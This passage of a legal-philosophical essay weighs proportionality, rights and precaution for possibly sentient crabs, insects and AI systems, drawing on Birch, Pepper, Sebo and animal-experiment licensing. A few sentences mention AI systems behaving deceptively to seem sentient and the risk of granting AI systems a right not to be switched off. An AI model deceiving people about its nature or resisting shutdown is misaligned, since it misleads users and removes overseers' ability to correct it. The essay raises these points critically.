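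Gary Francione, an American lawyer and animal-rights theorist, thinks balancing already favours humans. In *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995), he argued that the law is supposed to weigh human and animal interests but treats animals as property. No rights protect the animals' interests, while their owners have property rights and the freedom to use the animals. Courts then tend to regard any suffering as necessary if it is a normal part of that use. A law against "unnecessary" suffering may therefore still allow cruelty that is profitable and forbid only pointless cruelty.

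The German ruling on male chicks partly supports him, because it let hatcheries keep killing them until a cheaper alternative was ready. But in the Zurich monkey case, protecting the animals prevailed over freedom of research, a fundamental right, although the monkeys had no fundamental rights of their own. So weighing doesn't always favour people, at least when a court takes the constitutional rank of animal protection seriously.

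Cochrane (2026), in *In defence of sentient rights*, lists other cases in which the law already limits human freedom to protect animals. British law has prohibited bear-baiting since 1835, the United States restricts the killing of endangered species, and a 2016 case in Nepal limited animal sacrifice. The American example is less convincing, because protecting a rare species is not the same as protecting each animal for its own sake. All three show that human freedom can be limited, but they hardly show that courts are weighing comparable things. Francione's criticism is strongest when the law regulates only *how* people use animals, not whether they should use them at all.

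In a 2020 article on legal animal rights, the legal scholar Saskia Stucki distinguished simple rights from fundamental ones. Existing welfare laws can be read as giving animals simple rights, such as a right not to suffer unnecessarily, but people can override these for quite minor reasons. Fundamental rights, which animals lack, would protect their most important interests, and the state would need a strong justification to restrict them.

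Stucki's fundamental rights could still be balanced against other interests, but an animal would have a right of its own, and those who wanted to harm it would have to justify doing so. If a crab had only a simple right, a cook might override it by pointing to the price of a stunner, whereas with a fundamental right, the state would have to explain why that price justified letting the cook boil the crab alive.

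Adenitire makes a similar complaint about Birch's search for principles that nearly everyone can accept. Birch includes serious academic views that deny animals any moral status. Adenitire thinks this lowers the standard further, because someone who holds such a view may accept a duty to avoid gratuitous cruelty but little else. He prefers rights, though he concedes that governments are less likely to adopt them.

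That concession matters because Birch is looking for a standard that governments can use now. But his position need not conflict with Adenitire's, since a country could adopt proportionate precautions for crabs this year and still debate whether to give them rights. The risk is that politicians will treat the minimum everyone agrees on as all that anyone owes the animals.

Cochrane also wants to move in stages, and presents equal basic rights for every sentient being as an ideal by which to judge present laws, not a system to introduce at once. Fasel (2026), in *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, would grant legal rights by species, and argues that theories based on sentience leave out some human beings. Cochrane accepts that people who have permanently lost all consciousness would have no such rights, but says they are few and the law could still protect them for the sake of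 their families and wider social values. Granting rights by species would spare officials from testing individual crabs, but they would still have to decide which species qualify.

### Birch and Pepper on insects

Insects are a hard case for all these views, because people harm so many of them for good reasons. Birch mentions an insecticide treatment for mosquito nets that cramps the insects' wing muscles, leaving them unable to fly, so they starve. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them children under five. If every mosquito has a strong right not to be harmed, it seems nobody may use these nets.

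Birch believes that sentient beings have at least a right not to be harmed without adequate justification. He considers four ways to apply this to insects:

- Only animals with complex minds have robust rights. This might exclude insects, but it could exclude chickens and pigs too.
- Robust rights depend on an animal's relationship with people. Birch sees no good reason why the right not to be harmed should.
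- Insects have rights that human interests easily override. He thinks such rights would exist in name only.
- Insects have robust rights. People would then have to give up insecticides that protect their health and food.

Birch is dissatisfied with all four and turns to Mahatma Gandhi. In 1926 a mill owner in Ahmedabad asked Gandhi whether he could kill about 60 stray dogs, some of which had rabies, when he couldn't reliably tell which ones were infected. Gandhi said yes. He thought people should avoid harming living things, but a duty to care for themselves or others could override this if the harm was unavoidable, they kept it as small as possible, and they had considered every alternative. Birch limits the principle to beings that are plausibly sentient. He adds that the duty of care must come from a role compatible with a sincere commitment to nonviolence, so a slaughterhouse owner can't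 justify killing animals by citing a duty to his employees.

*In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* (Pepper 2026) replies that Birch rejects robust rights too quickly. A robust right doesn't have to prevail in every conflict. People may break into a car to get a dying stranger to hospital, even though the owner has a right to the car. Avoiding malaria is a fundamental interest, so people might be justified in killing mosquitoes even if mosquitoes have robust rights. One possible reason Pepper suggests is that suffering or death may be worse for beings with more complex minds. Robust rights would still rule out killing insects just because their buzzing is annoying.

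Birch answers that this overlooks the problem of numbers, because a single insect rarely poses more than a minor risk to anyone's health or food. Insects are a serious threat only in large numbers, and he thinks a robust right to life must protect an individual from being killed because of what many others do. He compares this with killing a whole population of dogs to prevent rabies. Someone might defend that policy, but they couldn't also claim that each dog has a robust right to life.

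His answer is persuasive about killing but less so about other harms. German judges upheld a night-time curfew on millions of people, most of whom posed little risk individually, and those people kept their rights. The state may sometimes restrict a person's freedom because of a collective danger, even though it may not kill that person for the same reason. An insect could therefore lack a strong right to life and still have a strong right not to die slowly when a quicker insecticide would work just as well.

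Pepper also disagrees with Birch about what happens to a right when people justifiably override it. She reads him as building exceptions into the right, so that a mosquito has no right against someone who uses a net to protect a child. In her view, the mosquito keeps its right and the person wrongs it, even though killing it is permissible. This leaves a "moral remainder", a continuing duty to look for ways to avoid such conflicts. She adds, citing Francione, that people create many of these conflicts. Dogs need flea treatments that kill insects and pollute rivers partly because people keep dogs as pets.

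Birch's reply doesn't address the moral remainder, but his principle similarly requires people to exhaust the alternatives and to reshape their lives so that they need less violence. The practical difference may be small, though Pepper gives a clearer reason to keep funding malaria vaccines after the nets are up, namely that someone still has a complaint. A court makes a comparable demand when it upholds a restriction but expects the state to keep looking for a milder one.

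Pepper's strongest objection concerns duties of care. Birch says that numbers don't matter once an exception applies, so a parent may kill a million insects to protect a child. Pepper asks why the parent could not also kill a million children to save their own. Birch replies that anyone guided by nonviolence must first try every peaceful option, and that these options almost never run out when dealing with other people. This explains why the case would rarely arise, but not what would make the killing wrong if the options did run out. Many people would want a theory of rights to explain that.

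O'Brien (2026), in *Ethics for a tragic world*, objects that duties of care fit large-scale good works badly. An aid worker who hands out thousands of bed nets has no personal relationship with the people who will use them. Birch largely accepts this. One could say the aid worker has a duty to humanity as a whole, but such a duty might also justify experiments on animals, which Gandhi opposed, and much else that Birch's framework was meant to limit.

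### A one-in-ten chance of having rights

Birch and Pepper mostly argue about what follows if insects are sentient. A different problem arises if a being has only, say, a 10% chance of having rights, because it is not obvious what treating rights as trumps would mean in that case.

One answer would treat the being as if it certainly had the right. Its possible right would then defeat any ordinary public interest, however large, even at a probability of 1% or 0.1%. People could hardly farm or build anything without violating some possible right. Another answer would give the being no right until the probability reached a threshold such as 50%. Rights would then give no protection to an animal at 49% and full protection to one at 51%, although the evidence about them was almost the same.

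Reducing the right to a tenth of its strength doesn't work as a compromise if the right is a true trump, meaning that it outweighs every sum of ordinary interests, because a tenth of it would outweigh every sum too. If some sum of interests could defeat a tenth of the right, ten times that sum would defeat the whole right, and the right would not be a trump. A judge can reduce a right that has a large but limited weight, but the judge is then balancing it against other interests.

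If crabs' rights are in doubt because it is unclear what kind of brain sentience requires, then probably all healthy adult crabs of a species have rights or none do. A 10% chance that they have rights therefore does not mean that one crab in ten has them. Boiling a million of these crabs would carry a 10% chance of violating the rights of all of them and a 90% chance of violating no rights.

A trump can still be useful under uncertainty if it limits the reasons people may act on. Lawmakers could decide that nobody may risk causing a sentience candidate severe pain for amusement or to save a few seconds, whatever the exact probability. Weightier reasons, such as preventing malaria, would remain open to argument. This trump is weaker than one that defeats every public interest, but it would prevent people from justifying such a risk by adding up a crowd's enjoyment. Someone would still have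 to decide which beings count as candidates and which reasons are too trivial.

Lawmakers can also create a legal right without first proving that a moral right exists. A statute could give crabs a right not to be boiled alive because they might suffer. The right would hold despite the uncertain evidence, so a cook could not defeat it by arguing that crabs have only a 10% chance of feeling pain. The uncertainty would matter again only if the cook claimed that the statute violated his own constitutional rights.

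## Where a possibly sentient being differs from a party in court

A cook who challenged a statute on crabs would be an ordinary party. He certainly has interests, he can tell the judges how the rule burdens him, and he is a single individual. Much less is certain about the crab, and less still about an insect or a computer program. Some of these differences make the comparison with a court case fail, while others are smaller than they seem.

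### One side of the scale may be empty

Judges who balance interests assume that someone on each side has something to lose. That was a safe assumption in the curfew case. But if crabs feel nothing, a judge who upholds a rule requiring cooks to stun them has weighed the cooks' money against pain that the crabs could never feel.

One response is to assume, for practical purposes, that any harm that might occur will occur. The philosopher Jeff Sebo discusses this view in *The Moral Circle* (2025) but stays neutral between it and multiplying each harm by its probability. In their review of Sebo's and Birch's books, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm can't justify assuming the harm. Some possible harms also exclude each other. An animal can't die now and feel pain next year, so nobody can consistently assume both.

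Multiplying a harm's probability by its size avoids these absurdities, but it treats very different situations as equal. A 1% chance of a harm of 1,000 units and a certain harm of 10 units both have an expected size of 10. A judge who is certain that a rule would spare someone a brief pinch may still find the harm too trivial to justify the rule. When the harm is unlikely but grave, a precaution will probably achieve nothing, but omitting it might be terrible. A judge who looks only at the expected size could therefore dismiss possible agony as trivial. The risk also doesn't average out over many cases, because the doubt is about the whole species.

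Caution alone does not settle what to do about such a risk. In *The varieties of precaution*, Tomasz Żuradzki (2026) asks Birch to distinguish more clearly between competing forms of risk aversion, because they lead to different policies. For example, if crabs probably feel nothing, two officials who can both call themselves cautious may disagree about whether to make restaurants stun them. The official who most wants to avoid the worst outcome will order stunning, while the one who most wants to avoid burdening people for nothing will not.

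The best repair is to say openly that the rule protects crabs against a risk, and then to state separately how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how much extra burden the public should accept to avoid the worst case. The last question often doesn't need an answer. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that ordinary expected value explains why doctors should have sedated Kate Bainbridge, the unresponsive patient who later described her pain. Even a small chance that she was conscious, multiplied by such suffering, outweighed the downsides of sedation. So the problem of the empty scale can be fixed, and easily if the precaution imposes little burden. If the burden is large, the result depends on an attitude to risk that the courts' test does not supply.

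### Speaking for a being that cannot testify

Courts expect the person affected to come forward and describe the harm, but they let guardians speak for infants and unconscious patients, who cannot instruct a lawyer. Courts are therefore used to parties that, like a crab, cannot speak for themselves, but a crab's guardian would have two problems.

One difference is that a possibly sentient being needs someone else to bring its case to court. German judges refused to hear environmental associations that called themselves advocates of nature, whereas Israel's Supreme Court heard an animal-protection organisation's case against force-feeding geese. In Zurich, an official advisory commission appealed against experiments on monkeys. An official commission suits cases of doubtful sentience best. The Zurich commission could appeal although the monkeys had no fundamental rights, and a statute could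 let a similar body challenge weak rules on crabs without anyone first deciding that crabs can suffer. A private charity can do the same work if the law lets it sue, but it chooses its own cases and needs donors, so ants might go unrepresented for a long time.

The other problem is knowing what to say on the being's behalf. For patients with disorders of consciousness, Birch would include relatives and recovered patients on the citizens' panel, though he accepts that even a close relative doesn't know what it feels like to be the patient. He quotes W. E. B. Du Bois, who argued for universal suffrage partly because "only the sufferer knows his sufferings". Unlike some patients, crabs can't describe their experience later or leave instructions in advance.

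A crab's representative can report what crabs avoid and what they will give up to avoid it. Hermit crabs that weighed electric shocks against the quality of their shells gave some evidence of a preference, if crabs have preferences. But nobody knows whether a crab would choose a short, intense pain over a longer, duller one, and a representative would need to know that to choose between a knife and a stunner that may cause a seizure. The representative should therefore argue that if the animal can suffer, certain things probably hurt it and certain measures would probably help. The question of whether it can suffer is better left to scientists, because someone paid to represent the animal has a financial interest in the answer.

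Even conditional advocacy requires some idea of what would harm the client. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong illustrate this with an omnipotent God, who would not count as a sentience candidate because people have little idea what could threaten God's welfare. A chatbot can testify fluently about its own suffering, but it may have learned from human writing what a suffering being would say. Birch would discount such learned signs, which would exclude most of what a chatbot's lawyer could offer in evidence.

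A body with a limited mandate and a legal right to appeal can make up for the lack of testimony from animals that scientists have studied. Nobody has yet found a way to do this for chatbots.

### Who has to justify what

In a constitutional case, the person with the right complains and the state must justify its action. Without agreement that crabs have rights, it is unclear who must justify their actions to whom. The answer can decide the case, as in the ties in Alexy's formula discussed earlier.

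John Stuart Mill had a good reason to start with a presumption of liberty. If anything people call a harm could justify a restriction, Catholics could forbid all other worship on the ground that it harmed them. Mill answered that speculative harms do not count. A defender of crabs can accept this, because an experiment in which an animal responds flexibly to electric shocks is better evidence of harm than an offended neighbour's complaint. Starting with a presumption of protecting the animal would instead put the burden of proof on anyone who might cause harm, who could then be asked to prove that even a plant such as lettuce feels nothing.

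The burden of proof can be divided. Someone who wants protection for an animal would first have to produce positive evidence that it might suffer. Anyone who wanted to expose the animal to serious harm would then have to explain why a precaution would be too demanding. The state would still have to show a cook bound by its rule that the rule was no harsher than necessary. *A risk assessment and phylogenetic approach* proposes spreading the burden of proof across broad groups of related animals, so that advocates would not have to start again with every species.

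Another approach requires no right-holder. Knutsson and Munthe, in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, argue that animals of doubtful sentience make claims on people's character. A decent person at least pays attention to how such animals fare and is cautious about what might matter morally. Carelessness is then a fault whether or not the animal can suffer, much as under Birch's second principle. The law can also impose such duties, as Article 20a does on the German state. But a judge applying a duty to be cautious would still need a standard for how much caution is enough.

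Dividing the burden works only if people can agree on what counts as positive evidence. Farhan Lakhany (2026) argues in *Walking the Tightrope* that Birch cannot set this threshold without taking sides. Lakhany's example is biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious. Birch treats this view as reasonable, but his criteria exclude plants and single-celled organisms because they require evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. Without that requirement, all life would qualify and the framework would give no guidance, but keeping it commits Birch to one of the disputed theories on which his framework was supposed to be neutral.

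Unlike Lakhany, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say that Birch puts biopsychism outside the zone of reasonable disagreement. The book supports Lakhany, since Birch calls the view "a reasonable but highly speculative hypothesis". But Birch also separates what people may reasonably believe from what has enough evidence to guide policy. He thinks a biopsychist can accept that distinction and hope for better evidence.

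This answers only part of the objection. The evidence that Birch counts comes largely from brains and from the behaviour of animals that have them, so a theory on which brains don't matter has little chance of meeting his standard. But the standard doesn't simply favour brain tissue, because it also rules out the guess that consciousness is in the part of the brain with the most neurons. That guess would put it in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which contains about 69 billion neurons, against 16 billion in the cortex. Yet people born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally.

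Courts aren't neutral about biopsychism either, since the law lets doctors take organs from brain-dead donors although much of the body is still alive. So Birch would do better to accept that his threshold favors some theories over others and defend that choice. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a way to make it less personal. A species might qualify if more than 20% of academics in relevant fields thought there was more than a 20% chance that it was sentient, though people would then argue about which fields are relevant. The burden of justification can be repaired, but only by giving up the claim to be neutral between theories.

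### Billions of parties, or perhaps one

Large numbers alone do not distinguish possibly sentient beings from parties in court, because judges often review laws that affect millions of people. But judges know what counts as one person, and they do not let a million trivial complaints cancel a basic right. Anyone who adds up the interests of insects may let many small interests cancel a person's basic rights.

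Sebo thinks that each of three views has a real chance of being correct: that insects matter morally, that all beings who matter have an equal stake in life, and that their interests can be added together. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that if all three are true, the driver of a runaway trolley that will hit either a human stranger or two ants should steer it at the human. In an earlier article, Sebo accepted in principle what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", that a population of ants would be preferable to one of humans if the ants had more pleasure in total and all else were equal, but he gave practical reasons for not acting on it. Insects may have bad lives on balance, since so many die young, and they might do worse without people to look after them.

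Those reasons could disappear if the facts changed. The reviewers ask whether Sebo's framework would allow a future in which people live modestly as maintenance workers on a planet covered with server farms, because the servers have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AI minds.

A court would avoid this result by comparing what a measure does to an affected individual on each side, without adding up the effects on everyone. Lawmakers could still use numbers to set priorities, for instance by telling inspectors to start with the industry that kills the most animals. They also don't need to count animals to protect them. The rule about whole orders of animals, which Birch (2020) defends on practical grounds in *Zones of precaution*, covers a class, as most laws do.

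Somebody who thinks that suffering adds up will find it arbitrary to stop counting, as this repair does, and the courts' test doesn't show that they are wrong. Comparing individuals is also hard. Birch asks whether a good year for a dog is worth as much as a good year for a person, or seven times as much, and concludes that there is not enough reason to prefer any particular rule.

With software, it isn't clear what counts as an individual. A company might run the same program in a thousand conversations at once. If the program is sentient, there could be one mind, a thousand, or something with no human equivalent. According to the newsletter *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib expect a related problem in liability cases, where the hardest legal question will be which AI caused the harm. They propose an "Algorithmic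 Corporation", a legal framework that would make AI agents identifiable and accountable.

That would give victims someone to sue, but it wouldn't reveal how many subjects inside the corporation could suffer. Counting minds can be difficult even in people. After surgery that cuts the main connection between the two halves of the brain, some patients cannot use what they see on one side to guide actions controlled by the other half. Philosophers disagree about whether such a patient still has a unified consciousness. The law can ignore the dispute because the patient has one body. A program has no such boundary, and its owner can copy it at will. If judges counted every copy, a company could outweigh its critics by renting computers to run more copies.

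The analogy with a party in court can still work for insects, despite their numbers, if lawmakers refuse to let many tiny interests add up to override a person's basic ones. It fails for copied programs, at least until someone finds a defensible way to count them.

### Mistakes that nobody discovers

Mistakes about whether a being is sentient can be impossible to discover. Judicial errors are usually discoverable, though many never come to light. A court may learn that it was wrong when a witness admits to lying, for instance.

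Some mistakes about sentience have been obvious in hindsight. In the 1970s, many American doctors doubted that babies felt pain, and often operated on them without anaesthesia. In his *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch argues that overconfidence about the absence of sentience has repeatedly led people to neglect serious risks. The examples are powerful, but they are a lopsided sample. Bainbridge could correct her doctors because she regained the ability to communicate. If another patient recovers and remembers nothing, that doesn't show that her pain relief was unnecessary, because she may have felt pain and forgotten it. The known mistakes would therefore mostly be wrongful denials of sentience even if the opposite mistake were just as common, so the historical record is a weaker guide to crabs than it first appears.

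Even a witness who can talk may be unable to give the evidence needed to judge whether a machine could be sentient. The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes replacing part of a person's brain with an implant that does the same job, and asking whether the person's experience has changed. If the person reported losing their vision, that might show that living tissue matters. Birch doubts that the test would settle the question, because a loss might instead mean that the engineers had copied the brain's workings at the wrong level of detail. If nothing seemed to change, another brain region might have taken over. The person could also be mistaken, because the implant would pass on the same information as before to whatever part of the brain produces the report.

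There may also be no fact about whether some beings are sentient. Birch considers it reasonable to think that sentience has no sharp boundary and that some beings are borderline cases of this kind. A decision to treat such a being as sentient would be neither correct nor mistaken.

People can test their methods on humans. Some patients who lose language after a brain injury later describe what they experienced in the meantime, which counts strongly against any theory that ties sentience to language. Human cases can also weaken evidence that favours animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that people constantly make trade-offs to keep their balance while walking, mostly without being aware of it, and that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board. A trade-off alone is therefore doubtful evidence of feeling, which weakens any argument that relies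 heavily on the evidence from hermit crabs.

Such tests can reveal a bad indicator of sentience, but neither they nor a scheduled review of the law can show whether a particular animal suffered. One part of the analogy therefore fails, because we can't expect a later court to know more and correct the mistake. Judges can still apply the proportionality test to the evidence they have at the time.

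### The price of protecting something that feels nothing

So far the errors that matter most have been failures to protect. Amanda Sharkey, a retired lecturer at the University of Sheffield with a background in psychology and computer science, emphasises the opposite mistake of protecting systems that cannot suffer. Sharkey (2026) argues in *Artificial Sentience* that sentience occurs in strongly embodied, living entities, and not in robots or in artificial systems without bodies. On her view, deceptive behaviour and people's habit of seeing human qualities in machines make AI systems look more sentient than they are. Keeping an open mind about what sentience can be made of therefore leads people to waste effort protecting such systems and to place inappropriate trust in what they can do.

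She is more confident in her claim about living bodies than Birch thinks the evidence allows. He agrees that it is reasonable to doubt AI sentience, because fine details of how living brains work may matter. But he also takes seriously the view that a system needs only the right large-scale organisation to be sentient, such as a central workspace that collects information and broadcasts it to the rest of the system. He also doubts that a real body provides anything that a sufficiently rich virtual environment could not.

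The drawbacks Sharkey describes don't depend on her being certain, though. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of feeling nothing, an elaborate welfare scheme for it has a 95% chance of being wasted. Evers, in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, also asks how precaution can be justified without evidence of sentience, and how much the change from carbon to silicon matters. Birch partly answers this by requiring positive evidence before he treats any system as a sentience candidate. But he would also require licenses for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing one. This precaution would apply before the candidate exists, so its defenders would have to rely on a forecast.

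Birch leans towards protection because he thinks that wrongly denying sentience often does more serious harm than wrongly attributing it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that "often" leaves room for many exceptions. Showing that one kind of mistake tends to be worse requires knowing how frequent and severe each kind is, and that depends on the science in dispute. Żuradzki likewise wants the priority given to avoiding one kind of mistake to be justified separately for each field.

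This demand seems right. An unnecessary sedative for an unresponsive patient or an unnecessary stunner in a restaurant does little harm, but an unnecessary right for AI systems not to be switched off could do great harm if one of them became dangerous. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch worries both that people will go on using AI systems as tools and playthings long after they become sentient, and that people will soon see sentience in chatbots that only mimic it. He adds that no reliable test can tell which is happening.

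The choice of precaution can reduce some of these harms. Telling the public that a chatbot has feelings might well encourage misplaced trust. A judge at the necessity stage might therefore prefer a code of practice for the engineers who build the chatbot, which need not have that effect.

Protecting a system that feels nothing would be a kind of mistake that courts already deal with. Every needless restriction burdens people for no benefit, and proportionality review began as a way to stop the police from imposing such restrictions. The danger is in extending a presumption in favour of protection from crabs to AI systems. Wrongly protecting crabs costs a restaurant the price of a stunner, but nobody yet knows how heavy a burden wrongly protecting AI systems would impose.

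## Giving reasons outside courts

Most decisions about crabs, laboratory mice and chatbots never reach a judge. A minister decides whether to regulate kitchens, an official approves an experiment, or a company sets the rules for its own AI model. Some constitutional lawyers think the main purpose of the proportionality test is to make people with power explain their decisions. If they are right, the test could still help outside courts.

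### From authority to justification

In 1994 South Africa was replacing apartheid with democracy, under an interim constitution that included a bill of rights. Etienne Mureinik, a law professor in Johannesburg, wrote in *A bridge to where?* (1994) that the constitution should lead to a *culture of justification*, "in which every exercise of power is expected to be justified". Apartheid had been a *culture of authority*, in which Parliament was supreme and the government relied on fear and obedience.

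Suppose a cook asks a minister why cooks must stun crabs. In a culture of authority, the minister only has to point to the statute that gives him the power to make the rule. A culture of justification also requires him to explain why the rule is worth the trouble it causes.

David Dyzenhaus discusses Mureinik's idea in *Law as justification* (1998). In the lecture *Dignity in Administrative Law* (2012), he argues that officials owed people reasons even under apartheid. The Group Areas Act of 1950 let officials reserve districts for one racial group. Nobody could challenge the statute itself, because there was no bill of rights, but lawyers argued that it did not authorise officials to act unreasonably by giving the biggest and best areas to white people. They usually lost, and Parliament could amend a statute to prevent further challenges. But to be sure of winning, the government needed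 Parliament to say openly that officials could act unreasonably.

The argument worked better in Canada. Quebec's premier, Maurice Duplessis, had a restaurant owner's liquor licence revoked because the owner had posted bail for Jehovah's Witnesses. The statute let the licensing commission cancel any permit "at its discretion". In *Roncarelli v Duplessis* (1959), Justice Rand wrote that no discretion is unlimited and that officials must weigh considerations relevant to the statute's purpose. They could not, for example, refuse someone a permit because of the colour of his hair. Dyzenhaus explains that in later cases Canada's Supreme Court told judges to defer to officials' interpretations of their own powers if the officials gave adequate reasons for them. In 2019 the court strongly endorsed the culture of justification by name, according to Johnson's *Vavilov and the "Culture of Justification"*.

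Cohen-Eliya and Porat (2013), in *Is Proportionality Culturally Based?*, use the same idea to explain why proportionality spread from Germany to most of the world. They argue that it suits an emerging global legal culture in which the state must justify everything it does. They also see a risk that it will displace subtler local rules.

The duty to give reasons can be very broad. Germany's constitutional court has read the Basic Law as protecting a general freedom to do as one pleases. A German can therefore demand a justification for almost any rule that restricts him, including a ban on boiling crabs alive, whereas crabs have no right to a justification if the state permits the practice.

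### Do reasons need a judge?

Klaaren (2014), in *Human Rights & South African Constitutionalism*, reads Mureinik as demanding justification from Parliament and independent bodies as well, though some readers think he was writing only about courts. Mureinik had found the habit of obedience in private institutions and individuals as well as in government. On Klaaren's reading, the four questions of proportionality review can be answered without a judge. A minister could explain to Parliament what a rule is for, why it should work, why nothing milder would do and why the gain is worth the burden.

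Mureinik's own examples involve judges, though. He imagined a government that bought a nuclear submarine before delivering the education its constitution promised, and then argued that the spending would create jobs and eventually benefit the poor. If the government was confident of its economics, he wrote, it should make the case in court, where others could scrutinise it. The judges would review the policy without choosing it themselves, and would have to uphold it if the evidence made it plausible.

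Kai Möller goes further in *Justifying the culture of justification*, arguing that courts are necessary as a matter of principle. He doesn't think the choice to involve them should depend on which institution produces the best results. He starts from the philosopher Rainer Forst's view of human beings as creatures who give each other reasons and expect reasons in return. Möller argues that because people disagree reasonably about politics, a government may adopt a policy that is wrong, as long as it is reasonable. But someone who bears the burden of an unreasonable policy is entitled to contest it, even if a majority voted for it.

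This is a good argument for giving the cook a court hearing, but it doesn't extend to the crab, which neither gives reasons nor expects them. For a being that cannot take part in the argument, results may be all that matter. If so, whether crabs need judges is a practical question, and a committee or a licensing office might serve them better. The objection that a vote is enough is also weaker for crabs, because they had no vote.

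So people have to receive the reasons on the animal's behalf. Birch says that those who bear a precaution's burdens must be able to understand its justification, because otherwise it is addressed only to an idealised image of them. When the animal is a crab, the person giving the reasons often chooses who hears them in its place. A ministry might explain its policy only to shellfish companies, which will ask about costs, and never have to answer questions about the crabs' pain.

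One objection is that officials who face no sanctions for bad explanations will learn which stock phrases meet the requirement to give reasons. "We have carefully considered animal welfare" fits every policy. Judges can reduce this danger but don't remove it. *'Loose' Proportionality Review in the European Monetary Union's 'Law of the Crisis'* argues that judges reviewing measures from Europe's financial crisis often invoked proportionality but hardly dared to question the substance of what lawmakers had negotiated. It links this loose review to a departure from the culture of justification.

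The objection is therefore more about what happens after a bad answer than about the absence of judges. Three existing arrangements differ widely on this.

| Arrangement | What needs a justification | Who receives it | What follows from a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Animal Sentience Committee | How ministers considered animal welfare | Parliament | Criticism |
| Licences for animal experiments | Each project | A public authority | The project cannot start |
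| An AI company's welfare measures | Whatever the company chooses to explain | The public | Criticism and perhaps lost trust |

### Ministers and the Animal Sentience Committee

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 relies on the Animal Sentience Committee to hold ministers to account. The committee may examine any government policy, report on whether ministers have paid "all due regard" to the ways the policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings, and recommend what ministers should do next. The minister responsible must then give Parliament a written response, normally within three months.

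Because the Act covers decapods and cephalopods, the Committee can ask about crabs and octopuses without first proving that they feel pain. Parliament has already decided that the evidence is good enough for this purpose. Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation, so the same procedure could one day cover insects.

The Act requires much less of ministers than proportionality review would. They must show that they considered the animals, but not that their policy was the least harmful available or that its benefits justified the suffering. A minister could accept that a policy hurts lobsters, say that the government prefers to protect jobs, and still satisfy the Act. The Committee can't block the policy, and a poor response from the minister does not make it invalid under the Act. By contrast, when the German government treated its consultation on hen cages as a formality, the constitutional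 court struck down the resulting rules.

A duty to respond can still be useful because it attaches a date and a minister's name to a decision that might otherwise be put off. England's promise of guidance on boiling crabs alive, for example, has no date. Cooks can't tell from it which methods are acceptable, and animal charities can't tell why the government prefers guidance to a ban.

In a report on live boiling, the Committee could require ministers to say whether they think a ban would add anything to the existing law, which killing methods they compared and why cooks need more time. Ministers could reply vaguely, but their reply would be public, and journalists and members of Parliament could quote it the next time the guidance was late.

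The Committee is more useful for exposing neglect than for resolving conflict. If a ministry forgot that a new fishing policy affects octopuses, the Committee could point this out and the ministry might well correct the policy. But if ministers know that a policy is cruel and want it anyway, their opponents can cite the Committee's report but can't use it to stop them.

### Licences for animal experiments

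Scientists who want to experiment on animals must justify the experiment before they start. Under the EU's Directive 2010/63, a public authority must decide whether each project's expected benefit justifies the harm to the animals. A similar Swiss rule blocked the Zurich monkey experiments.

The evaluation also covers the "3Rs", which the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Blattner (2014), in *3R for Farmed Animals*, explains them:

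- *Replacement* means using a method that needs no sentient animal, such as a simulator for training doctors to treat injuries.
- *Reduction* means using as few animals as good results require, for instance through better experimental design.
- *Refinement* means causing each animal less suffering, through anaesthesia, better housing or a less invasive procedure.

The 3Rs serve much the same purpose as the necessity stage in court, because they are used to check whether the researcher could learn the same thing with less harm to animals. The harm–benefit review corresponds to the balancing stage. An experiment can satisfy the 3Rs and still fail the harm–benefit review if it uses as few mice as possible, as gently as possible, to answer a question that hardly matters.

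Here the person who wants to cause the harm has to justify it, unlike in a constitutional challenge to a stunning rule. A scientist who fails to persuade the authority may not begin the work, so reasons carry more weight here than in any other arrangement in the table.

But the scientist has to justify only certain experiments. The directive covers vertebrates and cephalopods but not decapods, so its harm–benefit review protects an octopus and not a crab. The way people use an animal also matters. A researcher who wants to cause a pig pain needs approval for that project, whereas a farmer can dock piglets' tails without explaining to an ethics committee why it is worthwhile. Blattner thinks that if the law applies the 3Rs to laboratory animals because they can suffer, consistency requires applying them to farmed animals too.

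### What refusal rates can show

The rate at which authorities refuse applications is easy to misread. A rate near zero can make the weighing look like a formality even when it is not, as an invented example shows.

Suppose two countries each receive 1,000 applications for animal experiments in a year. The first refuses 5, but makes 600 researchers use fewer animals or give better pain relief. The second refuses 100, mostly because of missing documents, and approves nearly all of those a month later without any changes to the experiments. The first country has done far more for the animals, even though its refusal rate is 0.5% and the second's is 10%.

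Refusal rates also leave out experiments that nobody proposes. A researcher who expects a refusal may choose another method or abandon the idea. Once applicants learn what a strict system will accept, its refusal rate can be as low as that of a lenient system whose applicants have learned that it will accept anything.

A very low refusal rate is still informative when combined with other facts. If an authority refused almost nothing for years, rarely demanded changes and approved even severe experiments with trivial aims, it would be hard to believe that it was weighing harm against benefit. The best evidence would be the number of projects that met the 3Rs and failed *only* because the harm outweighed the benefit, since balancing protected animals in those cases when a search for milder methods would not have. A country that reported this number separately, along with changes in the expected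 severity of approved projects, would reveal much more than one that published only a refusal rate.

Falling numbers of research animals are also hard to interpret. Blattner credits the legal adoption of the 3Rs with perceptible success, citing a 50% drop in the use of research animals in Europe since 1970 and a 25% drop in the United States since 1985. But the first European directive on the subject dates from 1986, so part of the European decline came before it. Cheaper laboratory methods could also have reduced animal use without any ethical review. According to her source, numbers reportedly began to rise again from 2009, as genetic and stem-cell research grew.

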